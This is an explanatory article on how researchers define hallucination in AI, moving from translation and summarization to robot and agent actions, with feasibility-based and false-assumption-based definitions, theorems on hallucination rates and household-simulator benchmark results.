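# What counts as a hallucinated action when there is no reference answer

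## What hallucination means for text, and what changes when the output is an action

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is fluent output that a given source does not support or that the facts contradict. The term spread through research on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. The usual examples are statements, such as a wrong birthday given with confidence or a detail in a summary that appears nowhere in the article. Developers now also use these models to choose actions. A model may plan a household robot's task, click through a website or pick a route for a car, and researchers have extended the term to these outputs. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) applies it to decisions or reasoning that sound plausible but are inaccurate or would have unwanted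 effects.

A reader can check a sentence against a document or the facts, but a plan usually has many acceptable alternatives and no reference answer (a known correct output to compare it with). Anyone who calls a plan hallucinated therefore has to name the standard it fails, and researchers have named several.

### From unrelated translations to false statements

According to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, "hallucination" first had a favourable meaning in computing, where it referred to useful computer vision techniques such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution image. Psychologists use the word for a perception that no outside stimulus causes. Ji and colleagues argue that it suits generated text because, like such a perception, hallucinated text seems to rest on something real and is hard to spot at first glance.

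The unfavourable meaning took hold in machine translation. The table of definitions in *AI Hallucinations* (2024) credits Koehn and Knowles (2017) with one that covers fluent translations unrelated to the input. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used the term for translations "completely untethered from the source material" and showed that many common translation system designs could produce them.

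One such case comes from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022). The source was a German complaint that bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm. The English output described a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. Guerreiro and colleagues use "hallucination" in an early, narrow sense, only for errors where the output is detached from the source like this. A mistranslated name does not qualify, however serious the error, because the output still renders that part of the sentence, though wrongly. They had professional translators label 3,415 outputs, most of them chosen because some detection method had scored them as suspicious. The translators judged 2,048 correct and found ordinary errors in 1,073 and hallucinations in 294.

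Research on summaries kept the source as the standard but set a lower threshold for hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the input document does not support. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported spans in five one-sentence summaries (four by neural networks, one by the journalist) of each of 500 BBC articles. More than 70 per cent of the summaries contained at least one.

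The same work introduced a division that most later authors repeat, usually in the wording of Ji and colleagues:

- An **intrinsic hallucination** contradicts the source. An article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary gives 2021.
- An **extrinsic hallucination** is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. An article about COVID-19 vaccines mentions clinical trials without naming a country, and the summary adds that China has started some.

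Maynez and colleagues had drawn the line a little differently, by where the material came from. They called a hallucination intrinsic if the summary misused terms from the document and extrinsic if it added new ones. One of their intrinsic examples calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article neither confirms nor rules out. Under the later wording that phrase looks extrinsic, so even the most settled distinction in the field has changed between papers.

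Extrinsic additions can be true. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of those in their sample were wrong, but one exception was the year "2016" in a summary of an article on the London mayoral race. The article does not give the year, but the journalist's own summary does, so the reference answer itself contained a hallucination by their definition. In this research, the document was always the standard, even for the reference summary.

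The standard shifted again once people began asking language models questions without supplying a document. Researchers already distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. With no source to check against, many used factuality as the test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A recent survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), defines the term more broadly, as content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis.

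Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this widening. They argue that hallucination should mean inconsistency with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data, and they redefine extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date, since Paris had hosted the Games by then. Bang and colleagues call this a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer is consistent with the training data. Anyone who defines hallucination as plausible falsehood has to call it a hallucination. The disagreement is still open. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the narrower view and needs separate tests for it,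 one on answers written from retrieved documents and three taken from Bang and colleagues.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example in which the source text conflicts with the facts. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the reply is true. Both researchers compare a claim in the reply with something else, either the passage or the real world. Liu and colleagues build their definition on this comparison, requiring a specified reference world against which to judge the claims behind an output.

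### Why the tests do not carry over

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate hallucinated decisions with a car controlled by a vision-and-language model. The model directs the car to a petrol station that has closed and draws a route against the flow of traffic. It also reports pedestrians in front of the car where there are none, which leads to a wrong control command. Tests made for text can handle the station and the pedestrians, because each error amounts to a false claim that the station is open or that people are standing in the road. These tests don't apply to the route, which breaks the rules of the road without asserting anything.

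The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), calls this difference direction of fit and explains it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man walks round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical, but the detective's list should match what is in the trolley (a word-to-world fit), while what is in the trolley should match the shopper's list (a world-to-word fit). If the man took pork chops and the detective wrote "bacon", the detective can fix the mistake by correcting the list. If the wife asked for bacon and the man brought home pork chops, changing her list would not fix the mistake.

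Statements and descriptions belong with the detective's list, while commands, requests, promises and plans belong with the shopper's. The command "Fill the bath" is neither true nor false, and an empty bath doesn't make it mistaken, because the command is meant to change that. All the text definitions above depend on whether words match a source or the world, which is how the detective's list is judged.

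A plan can still be faulty. If a shopping list includes bacon and the shop has never sold any, the fault lies with the list. The list contains no false sentence, but its writer relied on a false assumption about the shop. One family of definitions of hallucinated action starts from this observation. Model outputs can also mix the two directions of fit. "The door is open, so I will walk through" contains a description and an intention, and the ordinary test for text applies to the description. When a model sends a robot only joint positions, the output contains no description to test.

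The intrinsic and extrinsic tests give odd results when applied unchanged to plans. Suppose an agent is told to clean the kitchen and its plan begins with fetching a sponge. That step is extrinsic because the instruction neither supports nor contradicts it. But nearly every useful plan adds steps that the instruction left out, and supplying them is the point of planning. Maynez and colleagues noticed something similar in open-ended writing such as fiction, which in their view requires a model to hallucinate, and they limited their definition to tasks with a source to be faithful to. The intrinsic test works somewhat better because an action can plainly conflict with an instruction, as when an agent told to buy a train ticket buys a plane ticket. But that agent has disobeyed the instruction without misreporting it, and definitions of hallucinated actions disagree on, among other things, whether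 disobedience and misreporting should share a name.

Hallucinated actions are also hard to identify because a task can have many right answers. A question about someone's birthday has one, but there are many workable ways to clean a kitchen, and two good plans may share no steps. Differing from a sample plan is therefore poor evidence of a fault. Translations and summaries also have many acceptable versions, but each must preserve the content of the same source, whereas plans only need to reach the same goal.

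The number of right answers matters even to the theory of why models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and define a model's error rate, err, as the probability that it produces a member of E. They compare producing an output with the easier job of classifying one. The classifier receives a valid output half the time and a random error the other half, and has to label it. Any language model can serve as this classifier if one reads "valid" wherever the model gives the output a probability above 1/|E|. Writing err_iiv for the share of labels that come out wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), they prove, in the simplest case:

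err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must then produce many wrong ones. In a planning task where half of the plausible plans would work, V and E are the same size, so the ratio is 1. A classifier no better than a coin toss (err_iiv = 1/2) then gives a lower bound of zero or less, so the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees any errors. The bound is strong for birthdays because right answers are scarce, and planning tasks vary enormously in how scarce right answers are. The theorem also takes the division into V and E as given, but for plans that division is itself in dispute.

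The result of a plan also lies in the future, whereas Kalai's birthday was a settled fact before anyone asked about it. Chakraborty and colleagues describe Code as Policies, a system in which a language model writes programs for robots. Programmers can easily test the small functions in such a program, but they have to run a long program on the robot to find out whether it meets all the conditions in a request. This is a problem for anyone who wants a warning beforehand. Even after a plan fails, an observer may not know whether another would have succeeded, because running one plan leaves the others untried.

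### Checking without a reference answer

None of this makes plans uncheckable. Having no reference answer and having no means of checking are separate conditions, and translation research had already met the first without the second. Some of the detectors that Guerreiro and colleagues compared need a reference translation, which a translation service in live use does not have. The best of these was a quality score called COMET. Its reference-free version, COMET-QE, identified fewer than half as many hallucinations. A much simpler measure that also needs no reference did about as well as COMET. It is the average log-probability that the system gave to the words of its own translation:

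(1/L) · Σ log P(word k | earlier words, source sentence)

The sum runs over all L words of the translation, and a low value means the system had little confidence in its output.

This result is encouraging, but a low probability is only a sign of hallucination. In that study, professional translators decided which outputs were hallucinations by applying a written definition to the source sentence and the translation, and the detectors were scored on how well they agreed with the translators. A detector for actions can also work without a reference answer, but nobody can say how well it works until someone has decided which actions it should flag.

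A checker can judge an action without holding a reference answer. The checker may be a program, simulator, person or model that accepts or rejects the action. In chess, for example, Liu and colleagues propose using the rules and the position on the board to judge what a model says about the position. In one of their positions, a pawn blocks the way to Black's queen. The rules are enough to reject the claim that White can take the queen in one move, and they would reject an attempt to play that capture for the same reason. A program can apply these rules without calculating or being given White's best move.

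Driving software uses checks of the same kind. In Agent-Driver, a system that Chakraborty and colleagues review, a language model proposes a path for the car, and a separate test checks whether the car would hit anything along it. If it would, the model has to revise the path. The test doesn't need a correct path for comparison. In a short study, the system's developers recorded no invalid outputs with this revision step in place.

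Failing such a test is strong evidence that an action is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is right. A path can miss every obstacle and still lead away from the destination, or the wrong way down a street, because the collision test checks only for collisions. A simulator covers more, since it stores a whole situation and rules for how actions change it, but it depends on what its builders put in. If its map still marks the closed petrol station as open, the drive there will pass. Two competent checkers can therefore disagree about one action because they apply different rules or contain different facts.

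### A shirt to clean

To compare the choices, suppose a robot must clean a shirt. It is in a room with a basin and tap, a bucket full of water, a shower, and a closed cupboard holding soap, and it has been shown all of these. The robot has been told that a house rule forbids using the shower, but not that the water to the tap is off.

In planning terms, the state is how things stand at a given moment, including where the bucket is, whether the cupboard is open and whether water reaches the tap. The state can include facts that the robot lacks. An action is something the robot does that may change the state, such as lifting the bucket. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to reach a goal, here a clean shirt. A policy is the rule or model that picks an action based on what the robot has observed. A plan sets out its steps in advance, whereas a policy can choose again after each observation,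 for instance after a step has failed.

A precondition is something that must be true before the robot can carry out an action. To pour water from the bucket, the robot must first be holding it. A constraint is a rule that an action must not break. It may be physical, like the most weight the arm can lift, or set by people, like the ban on the shower. An unmet precondition prevents the action, but a robot can break a rule set by people and carry on.

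Suppose now that a model controlling the robot proposes one of these six actions:

- **(A)** Open the washing machine. There is no washing machine.
- **(B)** Take the soap without opening the cupboard.
- **(C)** Wash the shirt in the shower.
- **(D)** Fill the basin from the tap.
- **(E)** Carry the bucket away and back again before washing the shirt.
- **(F)** Report that nothing can be done.

This task has no answer key. The robot might wash the shirt in the bucket or pour the water into the basin first, and it might fetch the soap before or after that. The reader, unlike the robot, has all the relevant facts about the room, including the state of the tap. If two people who share those facts still disagree about which of the six actions are hallucinated, they mean different things by "hallucinated".

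## The view that a hallucinated action is one that cannot be carried out

Under the simplest definition, an action is hallucinated if the agent cannot carry it out in the actual state of the world, and feasible if the agent can. For example, a robot that tries to open a washing machine in a room without one is attempting a hallucinated action, whatever its reasons for trying.

The main argument for this definition is that it needs no reference answer. There may be many good plans for washing a shirt, but none depends on a step the robot cannot perform. A checker that has the facts of the room and the rules of physics can therefore reject such a step. Classical planning software has long validated plans in much the same way.

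Observers can also apply the definition without guessing what the agent believes. Even if a model sends a robot only joint positions, anyone can see whether the arm hits the table. An engineer has the same reason to stop the arm before it hits whether the model misjudged the distance, ignored the table or produced a meaningless number.

### Soh and Lim's definitions

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, give this view a mathematical form. They study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, and they use three definitions:

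- The **physical validity oracle** is a function f_phys(s, a). It equals 1 if executing action a from state s respects the relevant physical and environmental constraints, and 0 if it does not.
- An **action hallucination** is an action a that the model generates in state s and for which f_phys(s, a) = 0.
- A **plan hallucination** is a sequence of actions that contains at least one action hallucination or that ends without reaching the goal.

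The function is called an "oracle" because it is correct by definition, whether or not any engineer could compute it. When the action is a whole movement, the function checks every intermediate state, so a movement fails if the arm would pass through a shelf, even if its final position is sensible. Because these models choose actions partly at random, Soh and Lim define a hallucination rate H(s), the probability that the model generates an invalid action in state s.

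The definition of a plan hallucination covers much more than feasibility. A robot asked to clean a shirt could make fifty movements without error and still leave the shirt dirty, which would be a plan hallucination with no action hallucinations. Every plan for an unsolvable task would also count, so Soh and Lim concentrate on tasks that some plan can solve.

Their account of valid actions also covers more than physics. They include "task-specific feasibility constraints" in f_phys, and they describe safe states as both physically consistent and constraint-satisfying. The mathematics would allow a user to add the house rule against the shower. Washing the shirt there would then be an action hallucination, although the robot could easily do it. The theorems would still hold, because they depend only on the shape of the set of permitted actions. But the definition would now cover forbidden actions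 as well as impossible ones, and someone would have to supply the rules.

In their main results, Soh and Lim assume that the model receives all the task-relevant facts about the current state, so that they can separate action generation from errors of perception. Every hallucination in those results therefore occurred when the model had all the relevant facts and no false information.

### Gaps between valid actions

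Many vision-language-action models generate an action by drawing random numbers, called noise, and converting them into a movement. The conversion is continuous, so a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the movement. Soh and Lim's first result follows from this property.

Suppose a robot has to get past a kitchen island to reach a microwave. It can go left or right, but any route between the two hits the island. The model turns some noise values into left-hand routes and others into right-hand ones. If the noise changes gradually from a "left" value to a "right" value, the route changes gradually too, so some value along the way must produce a route that hits the island. Soh and Lim assume that the forbidden set is open, in the mathematical sense, which means that routes close enough to a colliding route also collide. A small region of noise values therefore leads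 to collisions, and the model has some chance of drawing from it. More training data cannot bring the hallucination rate to zero while the model still covers both routes.

This argument alone would allow a rate of one in a billion. A second theorem puts a size on it. Suppose the valid actions form M separate sets, or modes, at least 2W apart, with a forbidden margin of width W around each. Let L be the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise, as long as the noise stays within a distance R of zero. Let p_i be the probability that the noise falls within that distance and produces an action in mode i. If the noise follows the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, then:

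H(s) ≥ Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_i) + W/L) − p_i] − q(R)

The sum runs over the M modes. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and q(R) is the probability that the noise falls further than R from zero. The reasoning is that an action leaving a mode has to cross a forbidden margin of width W. The action moves by at most L per unit of noise, so the noise must change by at least W/L for the action to cross. Each region of noise that yields valid actions is therefore surrounded by a layer of thickness W/L that yields invalid ones, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the minimum probability of such a layer.

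Take two modes with p = 0.45 each and W/L = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.45) is about −0.126, and adding 0.1 gives −0.026. Φ(−0.026) is about 0.490, which is 0.040 more than 0.45, so the two modes contribute about 8 per cent before subtracting q(R). With two-dimensional noise and R = 3, as in one of Soh and Lim's experiments, q(R) is about 1 per cent, so the lower bound is just under 7 per cent.

The 8 per cent is a minimum. The true rate in this example is higher, because the two modes account for 90 per cent of the probability and nearly all the remaining 10 per cent must be invalid. The formula is more useful for showing which splits are possible. Ignoring the tail, two equal modes with W/L = 0.1 can take at most 46 per cent each, so at least 8 per cent of the actions must be invalid. With W/L = 0.2, they can take at most 42 per cent each, and the minimum rises to 16 per cent. A smoother model has a smaller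 L and so a larger W/L. Developers usually want smoothness because it makes training more stable and movements more predictable, but here it raises the minimum rate of invalid actions.

Soh and Lim checked this on a toy problem in which an action was a point in the plane and the valid points lay in parallel strips. They trained a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, two common types of generator, and drew a million samples for each configuration. Hallucination rates rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips the model covered, and also grew with W/L. The experiment supports the mechanism but does not measure how often a working robot produces such actions.

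A model can avoid the problem by always going left, but it then loses the right-hand route. A designer can also add a discrete component that picks "left" or "right", followed by a continuous generator that produces a movement of that kind. The jump between the two options breaks the continuity that the proof depends on. Soh and Lim point to two systems with discrete components that performed better, but they add that the component making the choice now has to avoid hallucinations. For instance, it could pick a side that someone has blocked with a chair.

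### Narrow tolerances and long tasks

The second result concerns tasks that demand precision. To put a peg into a hole, a robot has to get the peg's horizontal position right in two directions, each to within some tolerance δ. The set of acceptable positions shrinks with δ². More generally, if an action consists of d numbers and the valid ones lie within δ of a k-dimensional surface, their volume is at most C · δ^(d−k) for small δ, where C depends on the surface. The model's chance of success cannot exceed that volume multiplied by the highest probability density inside it, so:

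H(s) ≥ 1 − C · δ^(d−k) · (highest density near the surface)

For the peg, d − k = 2, so if the tolerance becomes ten times tighter, the volume falls by a factor of 100, and the model needs 100 times the density to keep the same bound. Soh and Lim's test case was a simulated grasp of a mug. Each action had seven numbers, but the ideal grasps varied only in their height and their angle around the mug. That leaves five constrained dimensions, so a tolerance ten times tighter requires 100,000 times the density.

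A generator can reach such densities by squeezing a large volume of noise into a tiny range of actions, which Soh and Lim call collapse, or by mapping many separate regions of noise to the same actions, which they call folding. They prove that a generator that does neither must hallucinate more and more as δ shrinks. In theory, flow-matching models cannot fold because each of their steps is reversible, so they have to collapse. They can divide the collapse among many small refinement steps, and the number of steps required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Soh and Lim suggest this is one reason models that refine an action repeatedly do well on tasks involving contact.

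The bound assumes that the model spreads its probability over all d dimensions. It stops applying if a controller, perhaps guided by touch sensors, moves each proposed action onto the surface of valid ones before the robot executes it. The model may then propose an impossible grasp while the robot performs a good one, and whether the system hallucinated depends on whether the checker examines the action before or after the correction.

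The third result concerns long tasks. Soh and Lim call an action a progress action if it is valid and leaves the goal within reach in the steps that remain. For each step, γ is the model's chance of choosing a progress action in the most favourable state the robot could be in. The probability of completing the task is at most the product of these chances. If γ is 0.98 at each of 50 steps, the robot succeeds at most about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

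The bound allows for recoverable mistakes. A robot that puts the bucket down in the wrong place still counts as making progress if it has time to fetch it. But the 0.98 covers more than physical validity. A robot whose every movement was physically valid could still be limited to 36 per cent success if one movement in fifty put the goal out of reach. The result therefore concerns plan hallucination, not the rate of impossible actions. Checking and replanning at intermediate points helps because it turns one long task into several short ones. Soh and Lim also analyse what happens when the checks are unreliable.

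### What an object allows

Psychologists and roboticists were using the word "affordance" for what an agent can do with an object long before these theorems. The American psychologist James Gibson coined it for what an environment offers an animal, and developed the idea in his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*. A knee-high surface can serve as a seat, but knee height is different for an adult and a child. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the agent, and so does feasibility. One robot hand can lift a mug that is too wide for another, so we can't say whether the instruction "lift the mug" is feasible until we know which hand will be used.

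Google researchers built the idea into a robot system called SayCan in 2022. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as picking up a particular object. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be as the next step in following the instruction, and a separately trained function estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and executed the skill with the highest product.

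In the shirt example, suppose the language model gives "take the soap" 0.6 and "open the cupboard" 0.2. With the cupboard closed, their chances of success might be 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.18, so the robot opens the cupboard first. The language model's ranking was sensible for washing a shirt in general, and multiplying by the chance of success adjusted it for the state of the room.

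Newer planners still need to separate feasibility from value. Some generate many candidate plans with a diffusion model, score them by expected long-term reward and execute the first action of the highest-scoring one. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) describes how that action can be physically implausible from the agent's current state, because the score reflects only how desirable the plan is. The paper therefore treats feasibility as a separate signal.

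SayCan's second number is a probability, whereas Soh and Lim's oracle returns yes or no. Real actions often succeed only some of the time. Soh and Lim note that their framework can include chance by averaging over possible outcomes, but then the same command from the same state could count as a hallucination when it caused a collision and not when it didn't. Judging the command itself requires choosing a threshold that physics does not determine.

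### Failed plans in simulated households

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined in detail how plans fail. It tested 18 language models in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, giving them written lists of objects, states and relations instead of camera images. In one of the four tests, action sequencing, the model had to write a list of actions that would take the household from its initial state to a given goal. The simulator ran the list, and a program classified any error.

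The program first looked for errors of form. "Hallucination" was one of these, and it had a narrow meaning: the plan named an action or object that did not exist in the simulator. If the form was correct, the program put the following questions to each action in turn:

1. Do the object's properties allow the action? If not, it is an affordance error, such as opening a shelf that has no door.
2. Is the intended effect already in place? If so, it is an additional step, such as switching on a light that is already on.
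3. Is a precondition unmet? If it was never met earlier in the run, the plan has a missing step, such as letting go of a book that the agent never picked up. If it was met earlier but no longer holds, the steps are in the wrong order.

All these questions are about present and past states of the simulated house. The program could sort failures into several types without reference answers or a theory of what the model believed. This is a point in favour of the feasibility view.

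The best-known figures from this work need some care. The introduction gives 45.2 per cent for trajectory feasibility errors, including 19.5 per cent for missing steps and 14.2 per cent for additional steps, but does not state which models or tasks the percentages cover. A summary in the appendix has 41.2, 15.5 and 16.2 per cent for what appear to be the same quantities. The results for individual models have a clear base, the share of a model's plans in one simulator. Some of those for action sequencing are:

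| Share of plans (%) | Claude 3 Opus, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, VirtualHome | GPT-4o, BEHAVIOR | o1-preview, BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable | 69.5 | 81.3 | 53.0 | 91.0 |
| Invented action or object | 17.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Affordance error | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Missing step | 12.8 | 15.1 | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| Wrong order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Additional step | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

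The share of GPT-4o's plans in BEHAVIOR that contain a hallucination depends heavily on the definition. It was 1 per cent under Li and colleagues' narrow definition, but would be 47 per cent under Soh and Lim's, which counts every plan with an impossible action. Most of the difference is due to missing steps. The gap is much smaller for Claude 3 Opus in VirtualHome, where invented names were the most common error.

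Additional steps, meaning redundant ones, do not fit well into a definition based on feasibility. In a related test, models wrote a series of intermediate goals and a search program filled in the actions. In VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output was executable in 92.0 per cent of cases and contained additional steps in 24.6 per cent. Li and colleagues count such steps as runtime errors, but the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so at least 16.6 per cent of cases had an additional step and still ran to the end.

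This view is also doubtful for plans that are infeasible only because they omit a step. People who say "put the milk in the fridge" leave out walking to the fridge and opening the door, and the listener supplies both. Language models learn from text that people wrote for each other, so a plan that omits "open the cupboard" may follow the same convention rather than reflect a mistaken idea about cupboards. If the robot's "take" skill opened doors automatically, the plan would be feasible. Whether it counts as hallucinated under this view therefore depends on which steps the executing system fills in, as well as on the room.

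Later results support this reading. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same two simulators and a new hidden test set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, wrote executable action sequences for 81.9 per cent of the VirtualHome tasks and 80.0 per cent of the BEHAVIOR ones. The winning team reached 94.3 and 99.0 per cent. It had a large model write plans, returned the simulator's error messages to that model for up to eight rounds of correction, and trained smaller models on the corrected plans. The runner-up did no training but added rules to the prompt, such as opening anything closed before interacting with it. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' trouble to a mismatch between human ways of speaking and the simulators' requirements, not to a lack of general knowledge.

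In the same competition, the winning team's VirtualHome plans ran in 94.3 per cent of cases but achieved the goal in only 82.6 per cent. The plans that ran but missed the goal contained no impossible actions, so Soh and Lim can call them hallucinations only by adding the goal to the definition.

### Subgoals that the agent cannot reach

Some planners propose intermediate target states instead of actions, and a lower-level controller tries to reach them. Such a planner can propose a target that the agent cannot reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) calls these targets hallucinated and distinguishes two kinds.

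The main example is a small grid game in which the agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid lava and defeat a monster. A permanently infeasible target is an impossible state of the game, such as a grid with no agent in it. A temporarily infeasible target is a possible state that the agent cannot reach from its current state. For example, the agent cannot drop the sword once it has picked it up, so it can no longer reach any state in which it has no sword. In one experiment, about 3 per cent of the generator's targets were permanently infeasible and about 5 per cent were temporarily infeasible.

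A checker that tests only whether a target looks like a legitimate game state would miss all the temporarily infeasible targets. It has to consider the target together with the starting state. Zhao and colleagues formalise this using the probability that an agent following a given policy from that state reaches the target within a set number of steps. The target is feasible for that state, policy and step limit if the probability is above zero. This threshold is lenient, since it counts a target as feasible even if the agent would reach it only once in a thousand attempts. The definition also makes feasibility depend on the agent's skill, as Gibson's idea would suggest.

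Zhao and colleagues then trained an evaluator to recognise bad targets. It estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target, using the rule that the number from the present state is one more than the number from the next state. For a target that the agent never reaches, the estimate keeps rising. An evaluator trained only on states that the agent reached in the same episode has no examples of failure and may rate impossible targets as close, so the researchers added targets invented by the generator and states from other episodes. Planners that used the evaluator to reject targets pursued fewer infeasible ones and did better on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. The researchers could measure this because they chose games small enough to compute the true distances, which is not possible for an ordinary kitchen.

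*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a planner that uses a learned model of its environment. On PushT, a simulated pushing task, a planner without subgoals reached goals 50 time steps away in 52.7 per cent of trials. Adding a level that proposed subgoals lowered the rate to 38.7 per cent. Replacing the proposed subgoals with true future states from recorded runs raised the rate to 73.3 per cent, so the controller could usually reach a good subgoal when it had one.

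The planner's search procedure was part of the cause. It selected subgoals that led to the right final state according to the learned model, but some of them were poor intermediate targets. Caselli and colleagues restricted the search to the neighbourhood of behaviour in the training data. Success rose to 48.7 per cent, and to 64.0 per cent when the planner also fixed its sequence of subgoals at the start. At 75 steps, fixing the sequence did worse than replanning. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) presents another planner that limits its search space to keep its subgoals reliable.

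*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a subgoal that cannot be executed "a model-induced fiction". According to the paper, such subgoals arise because a planner working inside a learned model actively searches for the model's errors, since an error can make an impossible route look excellent. The planner fails because its model is wrong about what the agent can do, whereas the generator that produced the gap around the kitchen island had every relevant fact but blended two good routes.

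### One verdict for different causes

Judging actions by whether they can be carried out groups together failures with very different causes. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, includes a yes-or-no label for whether the agent could still complete its current subgoal by acting appropriately. Reasons for a "no" include a bug in the application, a limitation of the test environment, an unavailable file and a missing precondition. The label is useful for deciding whether to continue, but a researcher who counted every "no" as a hallucination would blame the agent for application bugs that would stop even a perfect agent.

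The right repair depends on the cause of the failure. A discrete choice between left and right may prevent collisions with the island but won't help a model that invents washing machines. A list of the objects in the room may help with invented objects but won't widen the tolerance around a peg. Defenders of the feasibility view can reply that a definition need not explain what it identifies. Li and colleagues' program first establishes that a plan fails and then classifies the failure. A developer can likewise use the yes-or-no test to block an action and investigate the cause separately.

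That reply works for invented objects and missing steps, because an observer can see what went wrong from the state of the house. It works less well for the tap, because the robot does not know that the water is off. Its proposal to fill the basin is infeasible, so by this definition it is as much a hallucination as opening a washing machine that isn't there. Yet a careful person with the same information would probably try the tap too, and trying it is a good way to find out whether the water is on. To distinguish the two proposals, an observer has to consider what each one presupposes and what the robot had reason to think, and the feasibility test was meant to avoid those questions.

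## The view that a hallucinated action assumes something false about the world

If an agent plans to open a washing machine in a room without one, the plan is infeasible and also assumes something false about the room. Some researchers hold that the false assumption makes the action hallucinated, and that the failure is only a result of it. Unlike a test of feasibility, this view distinguishes an agent that misreads its surroundings from one that reads them correctly but chooses badly.

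### Liu and colleagues' definition

Liu and colleagues, who used the Sherlock Holmes example to show that a definition must name its reference world, give the most explicit version of this view. They build it from four parts:

- The **reference world** is W = (S, H, R). S is the set of possible states, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules for which states and histories can occur together.
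- The **view** V(W, x) is the part of that world available to the model with the input x.
- The **conflict policy** P determines which source wins when two of them disagree.
- The **truth function** T(x, c) returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for a claim c, given W and P.

Let C(y) be the set of separate claims that a user can observe in the output y. The output is hallucinated if and only if C(y) contains at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false. A claim for which T(x, c) is "unknown" does not make the output hallucinated.

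Like the feasibility test, this definition needs the facts of the situation but no reference answer. Liu and colleagues treat a fixed set of correct answers as a special case in which the world never changes. In most agent tasks the world changes, and "the agent can see the key" may be true only if the agent picked up a lamp ten steps earlier.

In their example of a hallucinated action, a user tells an agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a web page's payment form. The page's code, which the agent can read, contains two text fields and two buttons, labelled "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a command to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn" and says it will click the Submit button to complete the payment. Liu and colleagues extract the claims that a button with that identifier exists and that a Submit button is available. They judge both false because the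 page's code is the reference world.

The user's instruction also mentioned a Submit button, so it supported the agent's claim, while the page's code contradicted it. Liu and colleagues specify that the code is the truth and that instructions cannot override it. If the instruction took priority instead, the verdict would be different.

The claim that a Submit button is available is also less clearly false than the claim about the identifier. In HTML, a button inside a form submits the form by default, so "Confirm Payment" is a submit button in function, though not in name. The agent still hallucinated, because no button has the identifier it used. But if it had clicked "Confirm Payment" while calling it "the Submit button", the verdict would depend on how the evaluator worded the claim.

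### Errors that the definition leaves out

Liu and colleagues separate hallucination from two other kinds of error. In both, the agent has correct beliefs about its surroundings, but in a planning error it chooses the wrong action, and in an instruction-following error it ignores the goal. They summarise the distinction as "error is about outputs; hallucination is about the implied world those outputs assume". A robot that carries a bucket out of the room and back before using it wastes effort, but its beliefs about where the bucket is may be correct. They call this a suboptimal but faithful plan and do not count it as a hallucination.

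The exclusion is again practical, because different causes need different fixes. A fuller description of the web page may help an agent that wrongly assumes a button exists, but not one that ignores the user's request.

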